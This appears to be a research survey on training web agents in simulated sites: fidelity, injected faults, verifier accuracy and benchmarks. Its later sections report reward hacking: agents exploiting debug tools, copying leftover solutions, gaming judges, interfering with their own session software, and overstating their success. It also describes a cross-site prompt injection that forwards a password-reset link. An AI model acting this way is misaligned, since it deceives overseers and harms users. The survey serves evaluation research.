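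The researchers also shuffled the layout of WebArena's pages without changing their content. The score of the agent trained on invented pages fell from 6.3% to 5.5%, while that of an agent from OS-Genesis, a method that gathers its trajectories in WebArena itself, fell from 6.2% to 4.4%. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that practising on one exact copy teaches an agent that copy's layout.

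DreamGym's results suggest that a simulator's accuracy has some effect on learning. Agents improved when Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on more recorded steps, although 10,000 steps were already enough for a success rate above 50% on WebShop. Removing the simulator's reasoning made its pages less informative and more prone to invented facts, and the agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Removing the program that generates new tasks of suitable difficulty lowered the success rates about as much, to 57.3% and 7.3%.

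### Better feedback in a less exact copy

More reliable rewards can make up for inaccuracies in a copy of a website. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes a test of this with WebArena's sites as stand-ins for real services. VeriEnv copied the sites, and the agents practised only in the copies. They improved more, and more steadily, than agents trained with PAE, a method that uses the original sites and has a language model judge each attempt. PAE's judge sometimes accepted an attempt that ended on the wrong page because the page contained something that seemed relevant. VeriEnv instead compares the agent's answer with a stored one.

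This comparison changes the sites, the tasks and the judge together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. VeriEnv's verifiers also made many mistakes, as described earlier. Even so, the less exact environment gave better results, which is hard to explain if likeness to the original matters most.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied a different kind of accuracy: whether an invented website is internally consistent. They had a language model generate 500 websites, with 6,842 tasks, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Some links led nowhere, some fields held placeholder text, and some products had different prices on different pages. Missing buttons and steps were less common but the most likely to make a task impossible.

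The system then repaired the sites before training, starting with the defects that affected the most pages and tasks. This raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Agents trained on the repaired sites learned more and did better on WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, an older set of small browser tasks. The repairs made the sites work without making them resemble any particular real site. If half of the tasks are impossible, the agent gets no reward for acting correctly on them, so reinforcement learning wastes at least half of its attempts. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial rewards for progress that the database confirmed, which may account for some of the improvement.

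The VeriEnv paper goes further and argues that websites have a much smaller sim-to-real gap than robots do, provided that the copy reproduces the site's functions and changes of state. A copied button can work exactly like the original, whereas a simulated robot arm has to reproduce friction and weight. But to meet that condition, the copy must also reproduce rules that its builder can't see from a browser.

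### Transfer to other copies

All the tests described so far took place in constructed environments, and so did two of the three main tests of WebAnything's copies. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 trajectories from those copies. On REAL, whose sites are imitations built by other people, the model went from solving 22 of 91 tasks (24.2%) to solving 31 (34.1%). It gained 15 tasks and lost six it had previously solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

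The results on WebArena-Verified are clearer but more uneven:

| Type of task | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| Navigating to a page | 22.2 | 40.7 |
| Changing data | 10.5 | 42.0 |
| All | 16.4 | 29.7 |

The agent got worse at finding information, even though about 78% of the tasks in the collection behind its training data involved finding information. The format of its answers is a likely cause. The benchmark requires answers in JSON, and when Xie and colleagues regraded the trained agent's answers ignoring JSON errors, it passed 105 of the 325 information tasks instead of 39. They did not regrade the untrained model's answers this way, so formatting may not explain the whole decline. An agent can therefore carry its browsing skills to a new environment and still fail there because it reports its results the way it learned to in the old one.

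Training on VeriEnv's website copies also raised scores on WebArena-Lite, from 7.9% to 13.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 3.0% to 12.7% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The training set excluded sites that overlap with the test, so the agents were applying general skills to unfamiliar websites. However, the training and test sites were all resettable copies, without advertisements, blocked pages or changing stock.

### Transfer to live websites

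Several studies from 2026 tested whether practice in simulated environments helps agents on live sites. In *Weblica*, practice on recordings raised the success rate on live sites by about 9 points. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a copy of a particular site helps an agent on the real one. They built working replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, recorded a stronger agent's successful attempts there, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on those attempts. The table compares their result with those of VeriEnv and WebAnything.

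| Training copies | Agent | Live test | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web | 13.2 | 20.5 |
| VeriEnv | LLaMA-3.2-3B | The same | 11.4 | 24.5 |
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | Requirements met in 44 easy Odysseys tasks | 19.7 | 26.0 |
| *Fara-1.5* | Qwen3.5-9B | The four sites that the replicas copy | 73.4 | 83.4 |

In *Fara-1.5*, success rose by 5 to 13.5 points on each of the four sites, even though the replicas had no advertisements and differed from the live sites in layout, speed and changing content. The "before" agent had been trained on a small amount of data from other websites, so it could already operate a browser. Awadallah and colleagues did not train a third agent on an equal amount of extra data from the live sites or from unrelated sites, so some of the 10-point gain may come simply from having more data.

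WebAnything's gain on live sites is the least certain. The agent met 54 of 208 requirements, up from 41, and completed four whole tasks, up from two. VeriEnv's gains are larger and compare well with those from ADP, a collection of existing datasets that includes recordings of real websites. Training with ADP brought LLaMA's score to 24.1%, almost the same as with VeriEnv's copies, but lowered Qwen's to 11.4%.

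All of these gains come from recordings or from sites with working code. Simia, UI-Simulator and DreamGym, which use a language model to generate the environment's responses, reported their main results on constructed benchmarks. Their success there makes transfer to live systems plausible, but a benchmark with tidy pages and reliable tools may not reveal the weaknesses that a live site would.

### A direct contest between copies and live sites

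*WebHarbor*, which had grown to 153 websites by November 2026, allows the closest comparison between training on copied websites and training on live ones. AIMING Lab started from the same fine-tuned 4B model as Yang and colleagues' *OpenWebRL* and used the same training method and GPT-4.1 judge for rewards. *OpenWebRL* used 2,102 training tasks from 704 live sites, while *WebHarbor* used 2,288 from 123 copies.

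| Test | Before reinforcement learning, % | Trained on live sites, % | Trained on copies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena, 226 tasks (replicas) | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena, agent has to log in | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |

On the live web, the agent trained on copies did at least as well as the one trained on live sites. The exact margin is doubtful because AIMING Lab took the first two columns of the live results from the *OpenWebRL* paper, so the agents were tested on the sites at different times. The scores also leave out invalid attempts. Since bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks in AIMING Lab's experiments, the agents were probably scored on different sets of tasks. This difference could easily account for a lead of 3.4 points.

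Familiarity with the sites may have helped too, because the 123 copies imitate sites that appear in Online-Mind2Web, although the tasks are new. But this can't explain the 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager, whose 15 sites AIMING Lab kept out of the training set.

The WebArena results suggest that copies did so well because they let the agent practise actions it could not safely try on live sites. Live training has to avoid logins, purchases and other lasting changes, whereas about a third of WebHarbor's tasks require the agent to log in and slightly more than a third change stored data. Practice on live sites left the agent worse at WebArena than before. The agent trained on copies had its largest lead over the live-trained agent, 21.4 points, on WebArena's transactions.

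Awadallah and colleagues found the same gap in the other direction. Their model Fara-7B, which had learned only from the open internet, completed 18.8% of tasks in six replicas of applications such as email and a calendar. Its successor, trained partly in those replicas, completed 71.8%, though it also had a better base model.

### More environments or better ones

If agents mainly need variety, developers should build many rough copies of websites instead of a few careful ones. In VeriEnv, agents generally improved on both WebArena and Online-Mind2Web as they trained on more copied sites, with no sign of a limit in the range tested. However, each added site also brought about 50 more tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from the variety of sites or the number of tasks. WebGym provides some evidence that variety itself helps, since removing half the subject areas lowered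 scores even though plenty of tasks remained.

The comparison between WebHarbor and the live web points the other way, because training on WebHarbor's 123 copied sites beat training on 704 live ones. People had checked each copy in two or three rounds of an hour or two, and the tasks covered parts of sites that training on the live web avoids. Awadallah and colleagues likewise argue that shallow environments add little however many trajectories they produce, and that more trajectories from the same environments can't replace new environments. They cite other work for this and did not vary the number of environments themselves.

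Xie and colleagues compared three sources of copies at similar numbers of trajectories. They fine-tuned the same model on each source and tested it on 189 tasks from *Odysseys*:

| Source | Trajectories | Training rows | Requirements met, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAnything | 661 | 5,520 | 10.4 |
| WebHarbor | 617 | 5,240 | 6.9 |
| VeriEnv | 663 | 9,244 | 6.4 |

A training row is one step of a trajectory as the model sees it. VeriEnv's data had by far the most rows but led to the lowest score, so the amount of data does not explain the ranking. Variety might explain it, because VeriEnv's trajectories came from only five sites, while WebHarbor's came from 16. WebAnything's trajectories followed the same quotas for sites and task types as WebHarbor's.

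That matching makes the difference between WebAnything and WebHarbor more interesting. In the earlier comparison, WebAnything's copies looked more like the original sites, but fewer of their functions worked. Appearance may matter more for *Odysseys*, whose tasks mostly involve searching, reading and comparing, than it would for bookings or refunds. But the two sources also used different tasks, and the three agents together completed only one of the 189 tasks in full. The comparison also has no untrained model, so it can rank the sources but can't show how much any of them helped.

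### An experiment that would isolate fidelity

To measure the effect of fidelity, a researcher has to damage one thing at a time in an environment that is otherwise the same. Real shop software such as Magento, which WebArena uses, would suit this well. The researcher would make several versions of the shop with identical customers, orders and tasks:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
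| Plain | The same functions, but simpler pages |
| Lenient | Cancels orders that the original would refuse to cancel |
| Forgetful | Sometimes fails to return a cancelled item to stock |
| Talkative | The same rules, but error messages explain what went wrong |

The same model would train in each version with the same method and number of attempts. The last version would test Simia's explanation directly, since only the messages would differ.

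The lenient shop can also produce wrong rewards. When an agent cancels the wrong order, the shop confirms the cancellation, and a verifier that reads the shop's database passes the attempt. To separate this effect from that of the shop's responses, the researcher would replay each attempt from half of the training runs in the original shop and base the reward on the result there. If the lenient shop harmed learning only when it also determined the rewards, developers could tolerate its errors as long as they had a reliable verifier.

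All the agents would then take the same tests in the original shop and in a different shop that none of them had seen. Only some of the tests in the original shop would involve the altered rules. A harmful error might show up only on tasks that depend on it. The researcher would need roughly 1,600 independent test attempts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when agents succeed about half the time, as well as several training runs to allow for luck in training. Many of the comparisons above use a few dozen or a few hundred tasks.

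A second experiment could compare the effects of fidelity and variety. Four groups of agents would each make 10,000 attempts, with the same mix of searches, purchases and cancellations. One group would train in ten carefully checked simulated shops, one in a hundred carefully checked shops, one in ten rough shops and one in a hundred rough shops. The results would show whether variety makes up for errors in the simulation or only adds to the benefit of accuracy.

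## Is instability a fault to remove or part of the task?

Scores and rewards are easiest to compare when every attempt runs under the same conditions, so many developers try to keep timeouts, changed pages and incomplete replies out of their environments. Others object that agents will encounter all of these in real use, and that an agent trained only with perfect tools won't have learned to handle them.

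### What random faults cost during training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for removing faults. They trained a small model to plan trips with six search tools. In some training runs, each tool call had a fixed chance, up to 10%, of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the agents with tools that always worked. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but at 10% the model learned more slowly and its final success rate dropped.

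Even a low rate of failed tool calls affects many attempts. The successful trajectories that Wu and colleagues used for fine-tuning averaged about nine calls. If calls fail independently, a nine-call attempt has a 37% chance of at least one failure at a 5% failure rate, and a 61% chance at 10%. The researchers' explanation is that these failures leave the agent with fewer completed attempts and fewer useful rewards. But because the test had no failures, the experiment could measure only the harm from training with them, not the benefit.

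### What a clean test can hide

MirrorAPI, which leaves out connection failures, is evidence that stability has a drawback. Guo and colleagues tested three agents with a version of it. Each agent either worked straight through the task or used a search method that let it go back and try another path.

| Agent | Pass rate working straight through, % | Pass rate with retries, % |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA v2 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
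| GPT-4o mini | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 30.9 |

The researchers had expected retrying to help more, and they suggest that it didn't because fewer APIs failed. They did not test this by adding failures back, so the reason may instead be that the newer models need less backtracking. But if the researchers are right, a developer who relied on this benchmark would see no reason to use retries, even though more than half of the calls failed in the audit of ToolBench's real APIs.

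Clean inputs can hide errors too. In the multilingual tool-call study mentioned earlier, which Liu and colleagues cite, all five models made more errors when the instructions weren't in English. The table shows the share of calls with errors.

| Model | English, % | Chinese, % | Hindi, % | Igbo, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
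| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |

An English-only test would have missed these increases and ranked GPT-5 fourth of the five models, although it made the fewest errors in Chinese.

However, this study does not require an unstable environment. A developer can give every agent the same Chinese requests and get the same replies from the tools each time. Critics' objection to clean environments is therefore partly that they lack variety, which a stable environment can include.

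### StressWeb: the same websites with six disturbances

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than WebGym, measured how much particular disturbances affect web agents. AI agents built ten websites for it, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, and people checked and corrected them. Each of the 149 tasks runs first on the clean site and then with one disturbance at a time. A program checks several milestones in each task, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The table shows the average share of milestones that eight models reached, which is higher than the share of tasks they completed.

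| Condition | What changes | Milestones reached, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9 | |
| Noisy code | The page's code contains split-up text and hidden decoys | 49.8 | 4 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing sometimes have no effect | 46.1 | 8 |
| Altered layout | Text changes size, and elements move or rotate | 45.8 | 8 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0 | 11 |
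| Double clicks, explained | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3 | 23 |
| Double clicks, unexplained | The same, but the page doesn't say so | 26.2 | 28 |

(The clean figure is the average of the published results for each model. The paper's text gives it as 54.3%.)

Computer science students reached every milestone under all seven conditions. They needed an average of 7 steps on the clean sites and 10.3 when each action had a 35% chance of failing. Repeating every failed action until it worked would take about 10.8 steps (7 / 0.65), so the students apparently noticed each failure and tried again.

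The agents often did not adapt. When some buttons needed a double click, over 96% of attempts included the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58.4% on the clean sites. One agent repeated the same action 92 times. The agents also became worse at judging their own success. In the worst case, they reported 5.3 times as many successful tasks as they completed. A company could detect a timeout in its logs but might not notice when an agent wrongly reports that an order is cancelled.

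The ranking of the disturbances depends partly on how severe the researchers made them. Bai and colleagues call a 35% failure rate moderate, but it is far above the 10% that disrupted training in the trip-planning experiment. The largest drops came from requiring a double click, which was the least realistic change because few shops do this. That test is still useful as an extreme case of a site whose rules have changed. The models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than today's best, so current agents may cope better.

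### Gaia2: events that don't wait for the agent

In most simulated environments, nothing happens until the agent acts. An agent can spend ten minutes deciding whether to cancel an order and find it unchanged, whereas a real shop might have shipped it by then.

*ARE* (2025) introduces Meta's platform Agents Research Environments, which has a clock that runs independently of the agent. A scenario consists of a starting state and a schedule of events. Some events happen at fixed times, and others follow earlier events. For example, a friend might reply one minute after the agent sends a message. Some events send the agent a notification, but the agent learns of others only by checking. If the agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so a scenario covering several hours can run in minutes.

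*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on the platform around a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The verifier checks each action that changes data against the expected actions, and accepts a timed action up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

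GPT-5's results show how much the clock matters:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Tasks that need many actions, % | Tasks with time limits, % |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

More reasoning made the agent better at ordinary tasks but too slow for those with time limits. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's thinking time, GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4% of the timed tasks instead of none, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 at high effort therefore ranks above Claude on these tasks if the simulation waits for the agent, but below it if the clock keeps running. Both models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents, but any agent that thinks past a deadline will have the same problem.

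Another part of the benchmark adds tool failures, changes to how tools must be called, and irrelevant messages. On 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without these disturbances, 35.0% at a low level, 23.8% at a medium level and 8.1% at a high level. The small rise at the low level could be due to chance. Because scores depend so much on the level of disturbance, a score means little unless the benchmark also reports that level.

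Despite this activity, the environment is repeatable. With the same starting state and random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), the same actions at the same times produce the same results. The agent's timing is harder to reproduce because it depends on the speed of the company's servers. Froger and colleagues therefore pause the clock during outages and delays caused by usage limits, then advance it by a simulated thinking time. They treat instability in the phone's apps as part of the task and instability in the service that runs the agent as a fault to remove.

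### Domain randomisation

Roboticists have long had to train robots in simulators that don't quite match reality. They use domain randomisation, varying the simulator during training so that the real world is likely to fall within the range the robot has practised in. In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, each parallel simulation multiplies the normal stiffness and damping of the robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3. It also adds small random errors to the robot's readings of its own position and to its movements. A robot that can do the job across this range should manage with real joints, even if nobody has measured them exactly.

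Liu and colleagues recommend the same approach for language agents, with typing errors, lookalike tools, timeouts and incomplete replies in place of friction and weight. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on a 3B model. They replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones and kept the rest of the reinforcement learning the same. The test had 199 short tasks, which they altered in up to 22 ways. Both versions of the model scored about 64% on the clean tasks. The last two columns show how many points each version lost under different disturbances.

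| Disturbance in the test | Included in the altered training? | Loss after clean training | Loss after altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Extra tools with the same or similar names | yes | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading tool names, costs or response times | yes | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| The first call returns an error | no | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The last row shows that the model became better at handling failed calls without having practised with any. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. Of 1,194 attempts with a failed first call, the model gave up without another call in 380 after clean training and in about 240 after altered training. Some of the extra calls were wrong, but successes rose from 386 to 492.

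Retrying isn't always the right response, though. The test gives full credit for trying again with the correct tool after any of its six errors, including one that denies access. In real use, an agent without permission should usually tell the user instead of repeating the call. *Bench2Robust* (2026) also criticises this work for leaving failed tool responses out of training and for testing with only one failure, always on the first call.

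In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with tool failures, incomplete or misleading replies, and vague or inconsistent users. Their system, NoisyAgent, starts with a clean environment, then disturbs at most half of the attempts at each task. It increases the disturbances when the agent's success rate with them comes within 5 percentage points of its rate without them.

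It also scores the clean and disturbed attempts separately. Suppose that three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four disturbed attempts does. Scoring all eight together, as ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization does, would give each success +1 and each failure −1. Separate scoring gives a clean success +0.58 and a clean failure −1.73, while a disturbed success gets +1.73 and a disturbed failure −0.58. The agent is therefore rewarded most here for succeeding despite a fault, and penalized only slightly for failing because of one.

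On a benchmark with disturbances in six areas of work, an 8B model averaged 22.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.9% with NoisyAgent. For a 32B model, the average was 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 32.1% with NoisyAgent. Chen, Cai and colleagues also report gains on benchmarks without disturbances, whereas Wu and colleagues found that frequent failures lowered the score on a clean test. The experiments used different models and tasks, but a likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues applied a constant failure rate from the start and did not score the affected attempts separately.

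Two other projects choose realistic faults and teach agents to recover from them. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) recorded 177,700 tool replies in nine public benchmarks and sorted the errors, about 14% of the replies, into eight groups. In training, the system draws evenly from these groups so that the agent gets enough practice with rare errors. This makes sense for training, but a test meant to predict real performance should use realistic error frequencies. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts failures into recorded ToolBench trajectories and has GPT-5 write the recoveries for another model to imitate.

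### The same faults every time

A developer can combine faults with repeatable conditions by letting a fixed seed decide which calls fail. This function makes about 10% of calls time out:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

def times_out(seed, task, tool, arguments, attempt):
    text = f"{seed}/{task}/{tool}/{arguments}/{attempt}"
    number = int(sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest(), 16) % 100
    return number < 10
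```

The function `sha256` turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder after division by 100 lies between 0 and 99, and the call times out if it is below 10. The variable `attempt` counts how many times the agent has made that exact call during the rollout, so a second try gets a new number. Suppose that one seed gives these numbers for the task of cancelling order 1042:

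| Call | Attempt | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order("1042")` | 1 | 63 | reply |
| `cancel_order("1042")` | 1 | 4 | timeout |
| `get_order("1042")` | 2 | 81 | reply |
| `cancel_order("1042")` | 2 | 37 | reply |

Every agent that tries to cancel the order will get a timeout on its first try, whenever the task is run. All eight attempts in a training group face the same fault, so an attempt that recovers scores better than one that gives up. A simpler program might draw random numbers in sequence as calls arrive, but then an agent that made an extra lookup would shift all the later faults.

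The builder also has to decide whether the shop carried out a request that timed out. If the shop never received the request, the order is still open and the agent should try again. If the shop cancelled the order but its reply got lost, a second request is unnecessary, and a badly written shop might refund the customer twice. The agent can't tell from the timeout alone which of these happened, so it should look up the order first, as in the third row. The seed can also determine which case occurs, so that the agent practises both.

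For training, the developer would change the seed regularly so that the agent couldn't memorise which calls fail. For a test, a fixed list of seeds would give every agent the same faults. Running the same tasks with the faults switched off would show how much of an agent's failure rate is due to the faults.

This resolves much of the disagreement, because an environment with planned timeouts still counts as stable if its state includes the seed and the number of earlier attempts. The method also works with any kind of simulated environment, since the function can intercept a call before it reaches a replica, a generated program or a language model. Developers could use it to add the connection failures that MirrorAPI lacks.

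### Faults that nobody planned

Real failures tend to come in clusters. If each simulated call has an independent 10% chance of timing out, an immediate retry works 90% of the time, and an agent may learn to always do so. During a real outage, every call may fail for an hour, and the agent should wait or tell the user. A developer can use the seed to set a period when a whole group of tools stops working, but only if they think of that possibility. Combined faults are also easy to miss. StressWeb applies its disturbances one at a time, so it doesn't test what happens when a pop-up covers the page just after a click fails.

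Zhou and colleagues' results give some hope that practice with known disturbances helps with others, since their model improved at handling errors absent from its training. But it still lost 23 points when the first call failed, and the researchers had chosen the unseen errors from problems that other developers had reported.

A seed can only select from faults already written into the program. If a shop starts requiring a reason for every cancellation, a replica built before the change will not require one, whatever the seed. Developers would learn about the change from the shop's announcements or from an agent's failure on the live site. They could then add the rule to the replica so later agents can practise with it.

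## What a score in a simulator says about behaviour outside it

Suppose an agent passes 80% of the cancellation tasks in a simulated shop. That score predicts its success in a real shop only if the verifier marked the attempts correctly and the agent passed by cancelling the orders, not by benefiting from a flaw in the simulation. The agent must also behave in the real shop as it did in the test, which matters most in safety tests.

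### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people judge the same attempts.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic ways of grading attempts at desktop software tasks with the verdicts of human judges. Programs that read the software's stored final state agreed with the judges on 113 of 120 attempts, while a language model that looked at screenshots agreed on 95. Some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

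The checking programs needed a lot of repair first. In 450 trial runs on easy tasks, Wei and colleagues traced 76 wrong verdicts to the programs and fixed 68. Before the repairs, the programs' verdicts matched people's 85.2% of the time, only about six points more than the language model's did. The researchers had also left out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, for example because it couldn't tell whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes, so the comparison favours programs. The earlier example of REAL suggests that the opposite result is also possible.

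Grading by matching answers works well when the question is clear and the grading program accepts different ways of writing the same answer. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, such programs agreed with a language-model judge 99.87% of the time.

Language-model judges are often the only option on live websites, and their errors can be large. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such judges with human verdicts on a small web agent's attempts at tasks, 140 from WebTailBench (set A) and 106 from Online-Mind2Web (set B). The judges include WebJudge, which is Online-Mind2Web's own, and the Universal Verifier, which the researchers built themselves.

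| Judge | Model | Failures accepted, A / B, % | Successes rejected, A / B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

The published rates for set B imply that people counted about 17 of the 106 attempts as successes. WebJudge with o4-mini accepted about 51. Giving the older judges a newer model made them accept fewer failures but reject more successes.

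The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It also checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart. On set B it accepted about 19 attempts, close to the true number of successes, but only about 12 of those it accepted had succeeded. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but they still matter in reinforcement learning, where each wrong verdict rewards or discourages a particular attempt.

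The human verdicts aren't perfect either. People changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded when Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasons. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, because the people had missed a mistake.

### What WebArena-Verified corrected

WebArena's verifiers had faults that resetting the environment could not fix. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks and found ambiguous instructions and checks that didn't match what the task asked for. Some checks passed any reply that contained the stored answer, so if the right answer were 12, a reply of 112 would pass.

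According to its documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* requires the agent to return its answer in JSON, a structured text format, and state whether it was retrieving information, changing data or navigating to a page. A program converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" matches "January". It also checks a record of the requests the browser sent to the site, which lets researchers regrade old attempts without running the sites again. Among the errors this corrects, the original check passed an agent that opened the right page but never reported the data, because the check looked only at the page's address.

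For the one baseline agent tested, the corrections reduced the number of wrongly failed attempts by about 11%. The agent's score doesn't necessarily rise by the same amount, because the stricter checks also remove undeserved passes.

A separate review suggests that the original checks mark some successful attempts as failures. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations and had people review every attempt marked as a failure. The review raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points across the four configurations, and from 30.9% to 38.2% in the best one. People didn't review the attempts that had passed, so the corrected rates may be too high.

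These errors can also change the conclusion of an experiment. When Gan and colleagues gave one version of the agent 25 steps instead of 15, its successes fell from 49 to 43 according to the original verifier. After the human review, the counts were 58 with 15 steps and 57 with 25, so verifier errors caused nearly all of the apparent drop.

The corrected benchmark has its own flaw and can fail agents that complete the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents an agent that works through APIs instead of a browser. The agent can create the requested forum post, but the new verifier rejects the attempt because the browser never sent the request that the verifier checks for. For such tasks, the researchers went back to WebArena's outcome checks.

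The benchmark's "hard" subset also grew, from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in the documentation, so two scores on it may come from different sets of tasks.

### 39 passes or 105

ServiceNow justifies requiring JSON by saying that modern language models rarely have trouble producing it correctly. The 9B model that Xie and colleagues trained on WebAnything's copies did have trouble. It passed 39 of 325 information tasks (12.0%) under strict scoring, but with the same answers it passed 105 (32.3%) when the researchers ignored faults in the JSON.

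The 12% figure is the better prediction if another program has to read the agent's answers, because an answer in the wrong format may then be useless. If a customer reads them, 32% is closer.

### When training rewards a defect

A verifier's occasional mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning, because the agent can learn to cause them. Suppose an agent must cancel an order in a simulated shop, and the shop's builders left in a debugging tool that sets an order's status directly. In one of eight attempts, the agent happens to use the tool to mark the order as cancelled, so the verifier passes the attempt. The other seven attempts fail. Group Relative Policy Optimization then gives the passing attempt a relative score of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. After many rounds like this, the agent may always use the debugging tool. It will then perform very well in the simulator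 but will have learned very little about cancelling orders in a real shop, which has no such tool.

This is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from an environment that allows too much. A verifier that ignores side effects is a flawed reward, while the debugging tool is an example of an environment that allows too much. The developer has to change the scoring to fix the first problem and the environment to fix the second.

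Most of the documented cases come from programming environments. In the experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models asked to write code instead used existing solutions they found in the project's history or in leftover copies. This happened in training and on established benchmarks, so it could have inflated both rewards and published scores. The developers removed the copies and protected the test files from changes.

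An agent can also exploit a language-model judge. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with Gaia2's verifier, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, asked to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, found them in 409 tasks (22%). Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, and agents doing the tasks normally would exploit fewer. Some tasks had several independent weaknesses, so fixing one left the others open.

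Developers often discover these defects only by reading what agents did. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that many were first found in rollouts, after code reviews had missed them. Agents in 25 environments tested the limits of the system around them, for example by interfering with the software that ran their own session. In one environment for security exercises, this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. An exploit makes the score wrong even if it isn't deliberate. As *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out, an agent may open a file while exploring, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident.

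Defects can also punish good behaviour. *Avalon-M1* warns about environments that crash and report the crash as a failed attempt. If a simulated shop crashed whenever the agent opened a customer's full order history, careful agents would fail more often than careless ones, and training would teach the agent not to check the history. More attempts wouldn't average this error out, because it would always lower the careful agents' scores.

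### Zoo: testing security across linked websites

A web agent reads text written by strangers, which may include instructions meant to hijack the agent. This attack, called prompt injection, may start on one site and do its damage on another, for example when a forum post tells the agent to open the user's email and forward a password-reset link. In WebArena, each site is separate from the others, so a test there can't cover an attack that moves from a forum to a mailbox.

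*From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, by Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues from Mozilla, UC Berkeley and elsewhere, presents Zoo, a simulated web built for this kind of test. Zoo connects email, a login service, shops, collaboration tools and web analytics in one network. Each application runs in its own container but can exchange data with the others. *MUZZLE* (2026), a paper on attacks against web agents, reports that Zoo's pages are up to 16 times lighter than those of earlier environments, so large tests need fewer resources.

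As with other replicas, researchers can inspect the stored data and reset the whole network. This lets them see whether the agent forwarded the link, even if it never mentions doing so, and repeat an attack exactly after changing the agent or its defences.

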